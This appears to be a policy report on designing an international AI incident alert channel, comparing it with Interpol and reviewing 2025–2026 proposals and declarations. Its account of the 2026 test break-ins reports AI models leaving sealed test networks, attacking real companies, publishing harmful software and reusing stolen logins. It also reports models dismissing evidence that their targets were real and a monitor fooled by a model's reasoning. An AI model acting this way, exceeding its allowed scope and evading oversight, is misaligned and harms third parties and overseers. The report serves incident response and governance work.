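Interpol exists to help police prevent and suppress ordinary crime, but many AI emergencies would be accidents. Suppose AI agents at several hospitals begin deleting patient records on the same night. The cause could be an intruder who has taken control of them, a faulty update or a badly worded instruction. Other hospitals that use the same model need a warning before anyone knows the cause.

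Interpol's rules may leave more room for AI alerts than its mandate suggests. Interpol already helps find missing people and identify the dead after natural disasters, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. An Orange Notice requires a threat to public safety, not an offence. But the police would have to declare the threat imminent, and they might be among the last to learn of an AI accident.

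Police might also be the people a developer least wants to tell about an accident. Unlike the victim of a theft, a company that reports its own failure may be giving evidence against itself. If the report went to police in 196 countries, the company's lawyers would probably advise it to wait until it knew more. An accident channel would work better if the office that received the first report had no power to prosecute the sender.

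The neutrality rule also bans military matters, so Interpol might have to refuse an alert about an army's AI system that had gone out of control or about a theft by a foreign intelligence service. These could be among the most dangerous cases. Relaxing the rule for AI would be risky, because the rule helps states at war stay on the same network.

Expertise is the easiest of these problems to fix. Interpol's staff can trace a phishing site or sort extremist images, but that does not qualify them to judge what a stolen model can do. Governments already lend staff to Interpol and could lend it AI specialists. National bureaus can extend I-24/7 to other authorities, so a country could connect its AI safety institute or cyber defence centre. But each country would have to set this up itself, and some bureaus struggle with their existing work.

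Interpol would therefore need few rule changes to carry warnings about ordinary crimes involving AI, such as a gang's theft of model weights or a new method of fraud. It would be a poor choice as the only channel, because a government would have to decide whether an event was a crime, an accident or an act of state before it knew where to send the warning.

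## Proposals and promises for an AI emergency channel in 2025 and 2026

Designers of AI alert systems have mostly modelled them on health, nuclear safety, aviation and finance, not policing. The most detailed proposal, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), draws on rules for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and plane crashes, among others, but never mentions Interpol. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, ran an expert session in December 2025. Its report, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, names five fields with useful experience: chemicals, aviation, nuclear power, finance and public health. The declaration that several governments signed in Paris in November 2026 does not mention Interpol either.

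Systems for reporting outbreaks and radiation leaks suit AI accidents better than Interpol does, because nobody has to decide whether an event is a crime before reporting it. But their usual problem is governments that hide bad news, while Interpol has more experience with governments that send alerts they should not.

### The eight criteria

Gomez and most of her colleagues belong to a research group at Arcadia Impact, and one works at The Future Society. They wanted to help officials decide when an AI incident needs an international response. An official answers a series of questions that lead to one of three outcomes: escalating the incident to mobilise other countries, issuing an alert to give them information or support, or discarding the incident because it needs no international action. Interpol similarly uses some notices to request action and others to warn.

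The group considered 27 possible criteria and kept eight.

| | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? | Continue, because the framework excludes no field |
| 3 | Does the incident meet one of three conditions for immediate escalation? | If so, escalate |
| 4 | Is it part of a pattern? | If so, assess the related incidents together |
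| 5 | Has a recognised kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Must countries work together to respond or to stop it spreading? | If so, escalate |
| 7 | Will permanent damage have effects abroad that countries must deal with together? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Did a near miss or hazard reveal a danger that others may share? | If so, send an alert. If not, discard |

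The first two questions are filters. For the first, the official also records how confident they are about AI's role. An incident that involved AI goes forward even if it is unclear how AI contributed. If AI seems not to have been involved but the evidence is weak, staff look for more evidence before they drop the case. Health officials can similarly report an outbreak before anyone has confirmed the cause.

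The group left out intent because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. Unlike with Interpol, a government would therefore not have to classify the event before sending a warning.

### Immediate escalation

Three kinds of event lead to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm:

- An AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
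- Someone has stolen the weights of a model that would greatly increase the risk of misuse without its safeguards.
- An AI system has evaded the control of its developer.

The theft of the weights late on a Saturday would meet the second condition. The developer would need to know only that the weights had been stolen and that the model was dangerous. The developer cannot see what the thieves are doing with their copy, so if the rules required proof of harm, it might have nothing to report until a hospital's computers failed.

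The framework sets out when an official should involve other countries but not which ones, so someone would still have to decide whether to warn every member or only a few allies.

### Damage that nobody can undo

Gomez and colleagues measure the seventh criterion with D, the irreversible share of the damage, which runs from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). Officials estimate D separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and restoring social conditions such as public trust. If the developer can never regain control, the last two also score 1.

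Nobody will know the true value of D on the first night, so officials use the worst value that fits the first reports and revise it later. A stolen model that its developer cannot switch off would probably score 1 for control.

D also appears in a formula for the total damage: I = (C × N × D) + Cr. C is the cost to each affected party, N is the number of parties and Cr is the cost of reaching a new normal. If an incident cost 200 hospitals $1 million each and a quarter of the damage was permanent, C × N × D would be $50 million. The formula is only background for regulators. The decision to escalate depends on the worst-case D, which is sensible because few people could estimate the other figures in an emergency.

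### The test on ten incidents

The group tried the criteria on ten documented incidents.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Thousands of people used Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, including minors | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
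| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian network planted propaganda in chatbots' training data | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
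| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities about violent chats with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The results suggest that the framework is too broad to trigger an emergency channel. Half of the incidents led to escalation, and several of those had developed over months. Governments may well need to cooperate over deepfakes or chatbot users in distress, but not urgently enough to wake a duty officer. An emergency channel could limit its triggers to the three immediate conditions and incidents spreading faster than one country can contain them.

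The ricin case shows the problem with asking first whether AI was involved. Police abroad may need to know about a poison plot whether or not a chatbot helped, and Interpol could warn them with an Orange Notice without settling that question.

None of the ten incidents was a theft of model weights, so the test provides little evidence about one of the most important conditions. The group varied the details of each incident to see when the result would change. It acknowledges that ten cases cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might have judged them differently.

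### Weaknesses in existing laws

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models. Both have rules that depend on confirmed harm, which could delay reports of stolen weights. Both also assess incidents one at a time, so they may miss harm that builds up across thousands of small cases, or problems with no clear beginning, such as users' distress.

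Some legal tests are also hard to apply quickly. Under the AI Act, an incident can count as serious if it infringes EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A lawyer might need weeks to decide whether it does, so the group wants governments to agree on measurable substitutes beforehand and test them in exercises.

Better criteria would not help an official who lacks the information to apply them. Developers are usually the first to see a danger, but they have the least reason to report it. Each company may also miss a pattern that spans several of them. In the case of the Russian fake news, no developer's systems showed any sign of a campaign. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found it, so a channel that accepted reports only from developers would have missed it.

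Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Neither requires a government to pass a warning to another country.

### Military AI and the neutrality rule

The framework excludes no field because the group wanted to consider every potentially severe incident. The group still discarded the Israeli case because existing laws exclude military systems. Gomez and Machado's summary of the work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, also gives military use as an example of what is out of scope. The full paper accepts that defence and security bodies would handle such cases in practice.

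A government would therefore be as unlikely to use this framework as Interpol's network to send an alert that its army's AI system had gone out of control. The framework would allow the alert, but no law would require it, and the government's generals would probably object.

The AI Act and Interpol differ more over stolen weights. The AI Act's military exclusion depends on the AI system's purpose, so a commercial model does not become military because a spy steals it. Interpol could treat the same theft as espionage. The AI Act's approach is much easier to use in the first hours after a theft, because a developer knows what its model is for but may not know who took it.

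It also carries a risk, because a warning about stolen weights could amount to accusing another member of spying, and Interpol's neutrality rule keeps such quarrels off its network. A standard form with no space for a suspect's name or nationality would reduce that risk.

### The Future Society's cross-border system

In May 2026 The Future Society proposed a system spread across countries for governments, international bodies and leading AI companies to detect, prepare for and respond to incidents together. The design has six pillars, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*. The society's report on the earlier session of 36 experts from 12 countries examines how such cooperation could work. Its recommendations had notable support among the experts but were not a consensus.

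The Future Society wants international institutions to set up secure channels for incidents that affect several countries. These would connect national systems without making countries adopt the same regulations, much as Interpol's network does.

Companies would have to report severe incidents and could choose to report near misses. Trusted intermediaries would collect information from companies and governments and share it in anonymous or combined form, as similar centres already do in cybersecurity. Governments would decide in advance who leads in an emergency, what powers they have and when those powers take effect.

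The experts also worried that many response plans exist only on paper. Staff may have forgotten their training, and nobody may have tested the communication links under realistic conditions. The report recommends regular exercises, a recommendation supported by the broken email links that auditors found by accident at Interpol's American bureau.

Together these ideas cover a channel and a duty for companies to report, but they offer little way to check whether an urgent alert is true. An intermediary could compare reports from several companies over a few weeks, but it could do much less to verify a single report that arrived on a Saturday night.

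### Contact points open at all hours

The article *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* calls on every country to name a "24/7 AI emergency contact point". It also recommends that governments check whether their emergency powers cover AI infrastructure and hold joint exercises on model failures, waves of disinformation and outages that affect several industries. Countries with little AI expertise would get technical help.

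*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* also calls for national contact points. It points out that no international body coordinates responses to AI incidents. Its model is UN disaster relief, in which agencies work in groups that each cover one need, such as health or shelter.

The hard part of naming a contact point is choosing the right office. The Future Society report found that national AI safety institutes have much of the technical expertise but no enforcement powers, and depend on companies' goodwill for access to their models. An institute might understand a warning about a stolen model but be unable to make a data centre act on it. Regulators have enforcement powers but often lack the expertise to assess such a warning. Most of Interpol's national bureaus can at least start police action themselves. An AI contact point would need a similar ability to act,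 as well as technical expertise. One option is a regulator with the necessary powers and an institute's specialist on call.

Governments may not need a new international body. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes from earlier crises that countries respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Chatham House suggests the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. That might settle the procedures fairly quickly, but night staff would still need funding.

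### The calls of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which says that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. More than 20 leaders backed the call, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They wanted mandatory safety tests, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution. By 6 November, thirty countries and the European Union had endorsed the call, according to The Future Society.

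Two days after the call appeared, AI scientists and company leaders briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a common way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid reporting and for secure channels between governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure. His request came the closest of those made at the meeting to an AI emergency channel. Including the operators would help, because they may be the only people who can switch off an affected system.

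### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory states: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It counts ten companies, adding Sakana AI.

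The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Without the two leading AI powers, the call could not connect the governments most likely to need to warn each other about an advanced model.

Macron said everyone had made commitments, including one to share alerts better after serious incidents. The text is weaker. It calls rapid alert systems essential and says they should build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. But it only recognises the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

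The text usefully covers early signs of serious harm as well as incidents, so a theft of weights could count before anyone used the stolen model. Developers also promised ways to shut down models, but only for operations within their control, which would not include a stolen copy.

Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The criticism is fair for alerts, because a government could sign the declaration and then say nothing about a theft without clearly breaking a promise.

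### The Manchester Compact and the UN framework

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the planned Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

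A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Neither plan has an agreed text yet, so many details that matter for alerts are still undecided.

| | Paris Call | Manchester Compact | UN framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point | None | Not settled | Not settled |
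| Form of alert | None, though signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way | Incident reporting, with no agreed form yet | Not settled |
| Duty to send | None | Not settled | Not settled |
| Check on truth | Outside evaluation of models, but not of alerts | Independent safety checks, with details to come | Independent oversight, with details to come |
| Place for rivals | The United States and China have not signed | Both belong to the G20, as does Russia | Every UN member could take part |

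The Manchester Compact looks like the better opportunity for a first version. The G20 includes the countries with the most advanced AI companies and is small enough to test contact points quickly. A G20 system would leave out many countries that have data centres or could be victims, so they would need a way to join later. Britain could propose a short annex on alerts, which members might accept even if they could not agree on how to regulate AI.

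### Overlap with cyber contacts

The Paris signatories have good reason to build on cybersecurity arrangements. National cyber response teams already exchange technical details of attacks across borders, and an EU network, EU-CyCLONe, coordinates when a major incident affects more than one member state. A second set of contacts could waste time if each office assumed the other was handling the warning.

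But Gomez and colleagues point out that these teams mainly prepare for attackers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. The technical coordination worked well, although the cause was an accident that spread through a shared supplier. An AI emergency could be even further from the teams' usual work. If a chatbot helped someone make a nerve agent, a cyber team might not know which police and health officials to call. One office could still receive every alert if it kept and tested a list of the right people for each kind of danger.

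### Secrecy and reluctance to report

A warning can reveal an intelligence agency's source or a weakness in a company's defences. According to The Future Society, confidentiality clauses in contracts also often stop developers and the businesses that use their models from seeing each other's data, so neither can trace the cause of an incident.

Anonymous reports from an intermediary would help companies learn from one another, but in an emergency they could omit details that recipients need. For example, a data-centre operator cannot find a stolen model without technical traces of the theft. The sender could include the traces and withhold the developer's name, although other companies might still guess which developer it was.

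Companies may also keep quiet because reporting can damage their reputation and expose them to lawsuits and regulators, or because they fear that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law. The experts in London found no perfect solution. Voluntary systems miss serious incidents, compulsory ones can produce poor reports that companies file only to comply, and harsh penalties discourage disclosure. They recommended legal protection for companies that share safety information.

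The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body that runs its own information sharing among AI developers, argues that reporting rules must be precise and tailored to specific harms. Companies have an interest in keeping such rules narrow, but the argument is sound for an emergency channel. A developer can quickly tell whether someone has copied its weights, but might argue for days about whether an incident is "serious".

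Each developer could send these reports to its own government instead of to its competitors, and the government would remove commercial details before warning other countries. This would ease the competition problem, but it would also let a government hold back a warning to protect a national champion.

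## The AI break-ins of 2026 passed through an Interpol-style channel

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their AI models had entered real companies' computer systems during security tests. No international channel carried the news. The developers notified companies attacked by their models, and almost everyone else relied on public announcements and the press to learn of the break-ins.

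All three developers had used tests from Irregular, a company in San Francisco. In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional company so the developer can learn how dangerous the model might be before releasing it. The fictional company's network should be sealed off from the internet, but some of Irregular's networks were connected by mistake, and the models attacked real organisations.

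### What each developer knew and whom it told

OpenAI was the first to disclose a break-in, announcing on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August it said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff began the search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. On Friday they found three cases. On Monday they notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. Two had not noticed anything, and Anthropic still had not reached the third when it published the report on Thursday 30 July. Anthropic urged other developers to check their own tests,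 but the report does not mention telling any government.

Meta announced its breach a week later, on 5 August according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* or 6 August according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Irregular said the cause was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed.

Google confirmed its cases on 18 September, after most of its competitors had disclosed theirs. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, as saying the company had "ensured the three entities were made aware", but she did not say when. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. The accusation is fair if Google's staff knew in May, when the break-ins happened, but they may have found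 out much later.

| Developer | Break-ins | When staff found out | Whom the developer told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents, the earliest in January | 24 July for three, August for the fourth | Irregular and the first victims from 27 July, the public on 30 July and in September |
| Meta | One, undated | Not given | The public in early August |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Not given | The three companies, on an unknown date, and the public on 18 September |

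Anthropic's cases varied in severity. One model copied data from a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software in a public library that programmers use, and 15 real systems installed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's systems. A third model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real.

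### A thought exercise

The rest of this account is invented, except for the facts about the Mythos 5 case. Suppose that by July 2026 most governments had contact points on an AI emergency channel run by a small secretariat, and that the security company was outside the United States.

The first decision is whether to send a warning or a request for action. The library's own security systems removed the harmful software after about an hour, so nobody abroad had to stop it. But other developers might still have been running tests with the same fault, which calls for a warning to every member. Under the eight criteria from Gomez and colleagues, officials would probably also issue an alert, unless they decided that the model had evaded its developer's control, in which case they would escalate.

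The security company needs more specific information because it has to change its login details. The American contact point therefore sends a separate request only to that company's country, much as an Interpol bureau can send a diffusion to a single counterpart.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and version | 2026-014, version 1 |
| Type | Warning |
| Urgency | High, because similar tests may be running now |
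| What happened | During a security test, an AI model reached the internet and published harmful software, which 15 real systems installed |
| Probable cause | A test network that should have been sealed was connected to the internet |
| Who else may be at risk | Clients of the same testing company (name in the restricted part) |
| Not affected | Models on public release, whose safeguards would have blocked this |
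| Suggested checks | Pause similar tests, confirm that the networks are sealed, and search the records of earlier tests |
| Evidence | The developer's own records, which nobody outside has checked |
| Not yet known | Whether other developers' models have done the same |
| Who may see it | Contact points, AI developers and testing companies |
| Contact and next update | Duty officer's number, with an update within 24 hours |

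The form omits the model's name and any description of how the attack worked. A recipient can check its own tests without these details, and leaving them out reduces the damage a leaked alert would do.

### From the developer to the recipients

On Friday 24 July the developer's engineers confirm that the systems in their records are real. This check requires technical staff because a good imitation network looks much like a real one. A manager then calls the contact point in Washington and submits the form.

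The duty officer calls back on a registered number to confirm the report is genuine. An on-call specialist reads the relevant extracts and asks Irregular which other clients use the same set-up. Without that question, the alert would describe only one company's accident, and other clients would have little reason to check.

The secretariat receives the form that evening. Its staff check that the sender is authorised, that no important field is empty and that the text does not accuse another country. They do not verify whether the report is true. They publish it at once with a caution, as Interpol does with most notices other than Red Notices, and have it translated. An experienced duty officer can do nearly all of this without technical training.

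In countries with AI developers, the officer at the contact point calls each developer, and their engineers check whether their tests are connected to the internet. Most countries have no such tests, so the officer passes the warning to the national cyber team and acknowledges receipt. In the security company's country, the officer calls the company, whose technicians change the login details that night. Each contact point tells the secretariat whether it has found a problem or is still checking.

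The channel would have been a modest improvement on what really happened. The victims could have heard on Friday instead of Monday, and other developers could have started checking six days before Anthropic's public report. Irregular may have warned its other clients privately in the meantime, in which case the channel would have saved even less time.

An alert in the spring could have done far more. If Google's staff or Irregular knew in May that a model had entered three companies, a warning then might have led Anthropic to check its tests two months earlier. A channel would have made no difference if nobody had noticed the break-ins at the time.

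### Two corrections and closure

The next step of the exercise draws on Anthropic's later findings. In August its staff found a fourth case, from January, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their first search had covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access. They then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. In the exercise, the secretariat sends a second version of the alert and tells developers to search records from before April as well.

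A second correction concerns the cause. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, saying its models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew much of this in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and were willing to take harmful actions to complete the task. Anthropic also said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own explanations.

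That correction changes what recipients have to do. A developer that sealed its test network in July might think it had solved the problem, but it also needed to examine how its models behaved. Its search of old records might be unreliable too. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Engineers have to write a correction like this, and the secretariat has to send it to everyone who received the first version.

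The secretariat can close the alert once an engineer has confirmed that the fault is fixed, the victims have been told, and the contact points have replied or missed a deadline. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems, and by September Anthropic had notified everyone affected in its cases. The secretariat should not have to wait for METR's investigation, which under its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. It can note in the closing message that the investigation is continuing.

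### First variant: a finding too sensitive to describe

The form works well for a fault that recipients can check, but it would be nearly empty for the discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, but they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot judge how prompt they were.

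According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the discussions with the government began in the summer. The companies, and to a lesser extent Google, spoke to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and code-making agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models. They said they had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them did.

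In the exercise, the developer and the national contact point therefore do their parts, but the alert stops there. American intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and Beijing would learn from a warning to every member that there was something worth stealing. Neither VandeHei nor the companies mention Washington warning any foreign government before December, although banks and hospitals worldwide use internet encryption.

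On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in its guidance the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods but did not say anyone had broken them. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

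Readers had to guess what lay between those messages. The headline of Tangermann's article, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026), went well beyond the NSA's announcement, and Tangermann acknowledged in the article that no company had announced such a breakthrough. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official saying that people did not have to hoard food.

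Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on a family of the newer encryption methods. Outsiders could not tell whether the warning referred to this attack until 5 December, when the companies said the two were unrelated.

For such a finding, the channel would have to request action without giving the reasons. It could ask members to move critical systems to the new standards by a certain date. The "not affected" field would matter most. The companies' statement on 5 December in effect filled it in by saying that the discoveries did not affect the new standards. That line might have prevented much of the alarm if it had come three days earlier.

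Recipients would still have to trust advice they could not check. A Chinese official might suspect the NSA of steering other countries towards encryption it could read. The best reassurance is that the new standards are public, so any country's mathematicians can test them. A few outside cryptographers could also confirm that the secret finding is real. Anthropic similarly showed its theoretical attack to an outside group of cryptographers and the US government before publishing it.

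Not every finding of this kind needs secrecy. In July, Anthropic openly described two cryptographic weaknesses that its model had helped find, because neither affected any system in use (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

### Second variant: a military system

Now suppose the model belongs to an army. During a test on a network its operators believe is sealed, it enters the computers of a port in a neighbouring country.

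The alert may never reach the civilian contact point. Officers would report the accident to their own commanders, who would not want a rival to know what the system can do or that they lost control of it. Even if the alert did reach the contact point, the case would probably fail Interpol's neutrality test because it involves an operation by a state's armed forces.

Yet silence could be most dangerous here. The neighbour's investigators would find an intruder they could trace to a foreign army. From inside the port, a test that went wrong would look the same as an attack, so the neighbour might retaliate.

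An AI channel could apply a narrower rule than Interpol's and accept alerts about danger to civilian systems, no matter who owns the AI. The form would list steps the port could take to protect itself, and leave out the army's purpose and the system's design. The port's country would still learn who had sent the alert, and might not believe the break-in was an accident. The two defence ministries could better argue about that over a direct line, if they have one. Many armies would probably still not report the break-in, in the hope that the port never found out.

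### Third variant: a false alert against a rival's laboratory

In the last variant, a government whose own AI companies are behind wants to interrupt a competitor's work. Late on a Friday, it reports that a laboratory abroad has lost control of a model that is attacking hospitals, and it asks the country hosting the laboratory's data centre to cut the power.

A liar could fill in every field of the form, so a false request would look complete. If the secretariat published it immediately with a caution, as it did with the warning about tests, a nervous operator might shut down the data centre before anyone had checked. A Red Notice at least rests on a warrant or court decision, which a request about an hour-old AI emergency would not have.

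The channel could send warnings to every member at once, but send a request to switch something off only to the country where the equipment is, whose technicians would investigate before acting. Interpol has a similar safeguard for stolen passports, which only the issuing country can add to the database. A government that was really under attack could still tell other members what was happening on its own networks, so they could defend themselves without interfering with the laboratory.

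This would slow down a true request, and the host government might deny everything to protect its own company. But the delay would usually be short if the host had engineers on call, and a channel that let one member shut down another's laboratory would quickly lose its most important members.

A false alert could do harm even if nobody cut the power. To disprove it, the laboratory might have to show inspectors records of its research, which may be what the sender wanted. Independent reviewers bound by confidentiality could examine the records instead. People may also be able to profit from a false alert. December's encryption warnings moved markets within days, and anyone who knew in advance that an alert was coming could bet on the result.

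Punishing the sender of a wrong alert would be difficult. Anthropic had every opportunity to examine its own records, yet it published an explanation in July that it largely abandoned in September. An honest government working from incomplete evidence in the first hour will make worse mistakes. Penalties should therefore require evidence that the sender invented or altered records, not just that the alert was wrong.

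### Private firms hold the facts

Police usually control the information behind a Red Notice, because their own officers investigated the crime. In the break-ins of 2026, the developers and Irregular had nearly all the records, and the organisations that Anthropic reached did not know that a model had been inside their systems.

Outsiders also depend on each company's interpretation. Google said its models' behaviour was not a case of misalignment, meaning that they had not acted against their developer's intentions in any deeper sense. Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about its own models after a long investigation of similar incidents. The models may have behaved differently, but nobody can tell without access to both companies' records.

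The best reply is that governments can gather facts of their own. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in its tests had acted against real people and organisations. ABC News reported that the institute had declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it. A warning about Irregular's fault would not have helped the institute, because it had given the models internet access on purpose. But it had the records and engineers to act without waiting for a developer.

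Outside investigators can help too. Anthropic found its fourth case because it was assembling records for METR, and its agreement lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. That arrangement is voluntary, so a contact point would need a legal right to similar access to rely on it in an emergency. Only a few governments have staff who could use such access.

### Few countries would send alerts

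Every country has fugitives and borders, so every Interpol member has reasons both to send requests and to answer them. Advanced AI developers, however, are concentrated in a handful of countries. Those countries would send most of the alerts on an AI channel and suffer most of the embarrassment, while the others would mainly receive alerts. A small country with no AI laboratories might see little point in keeping an engineer on call for warnings about laboratories elsewhere.

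But the victims could be anywhere. Anthropic's staff found their three cases in a day but had still not reached one of the organisations six days later. A local official could have phoned it or sent someone there. Countries without developers could also report damage that a developer cannot see, such as an attack on a hospital by a model running on someone else's servers.

Interpol functions despite very uneven use, as the early searches of its passport database showed. The concentration of AI companies has an advantage, because a fault at one supplier explained break-ins at several developers, and a few telephone calls could have warned most of the people who needed to check. Small countries would get fewer calls, so an existing cyber team could take them.

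### A warning can reveal a capability

Police alerts also reveal information, but Interpol can limit the damage by restricting the full notice to police. An AI alert is harder to protect because the governments receiving it may be competing to build the same technology. Just from learning that a model has found a weakness in widely used encryption, a rival's researchers would know that the search is worth their time.

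The strongest reply is that such secrets may not last. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, and both companies expect others to make similar discoveries. If a rival is likely to make the discovery anyway, keeping the news from banks and hospitals mostly leaves them less time to prepare. This supports sharing the advice early more than it supports sharing the discovery, since defenders can replace their encryption without knowing how the attack works.

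Even the advice can lead researchers to the weakness, particularly if it names the methods to replace. A government can avoid some of that risk by waiting until its own critical systems are safe, but the delay would put other countries at greater risk. Anthropic and OpenAI learned of the weaknesses first and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A foreign bank that heard nothing until December lost months in which it could have started moving its own.

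The office that receives a secret discovery may also want to control the research behind it. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A developer might hesitate to report a discovery to people who can delay its next product. The companies in this case did report, perhaps partly because their own systems depended on the same encryption, but a developer whose discovery threatened only other people would have less reason to do so.
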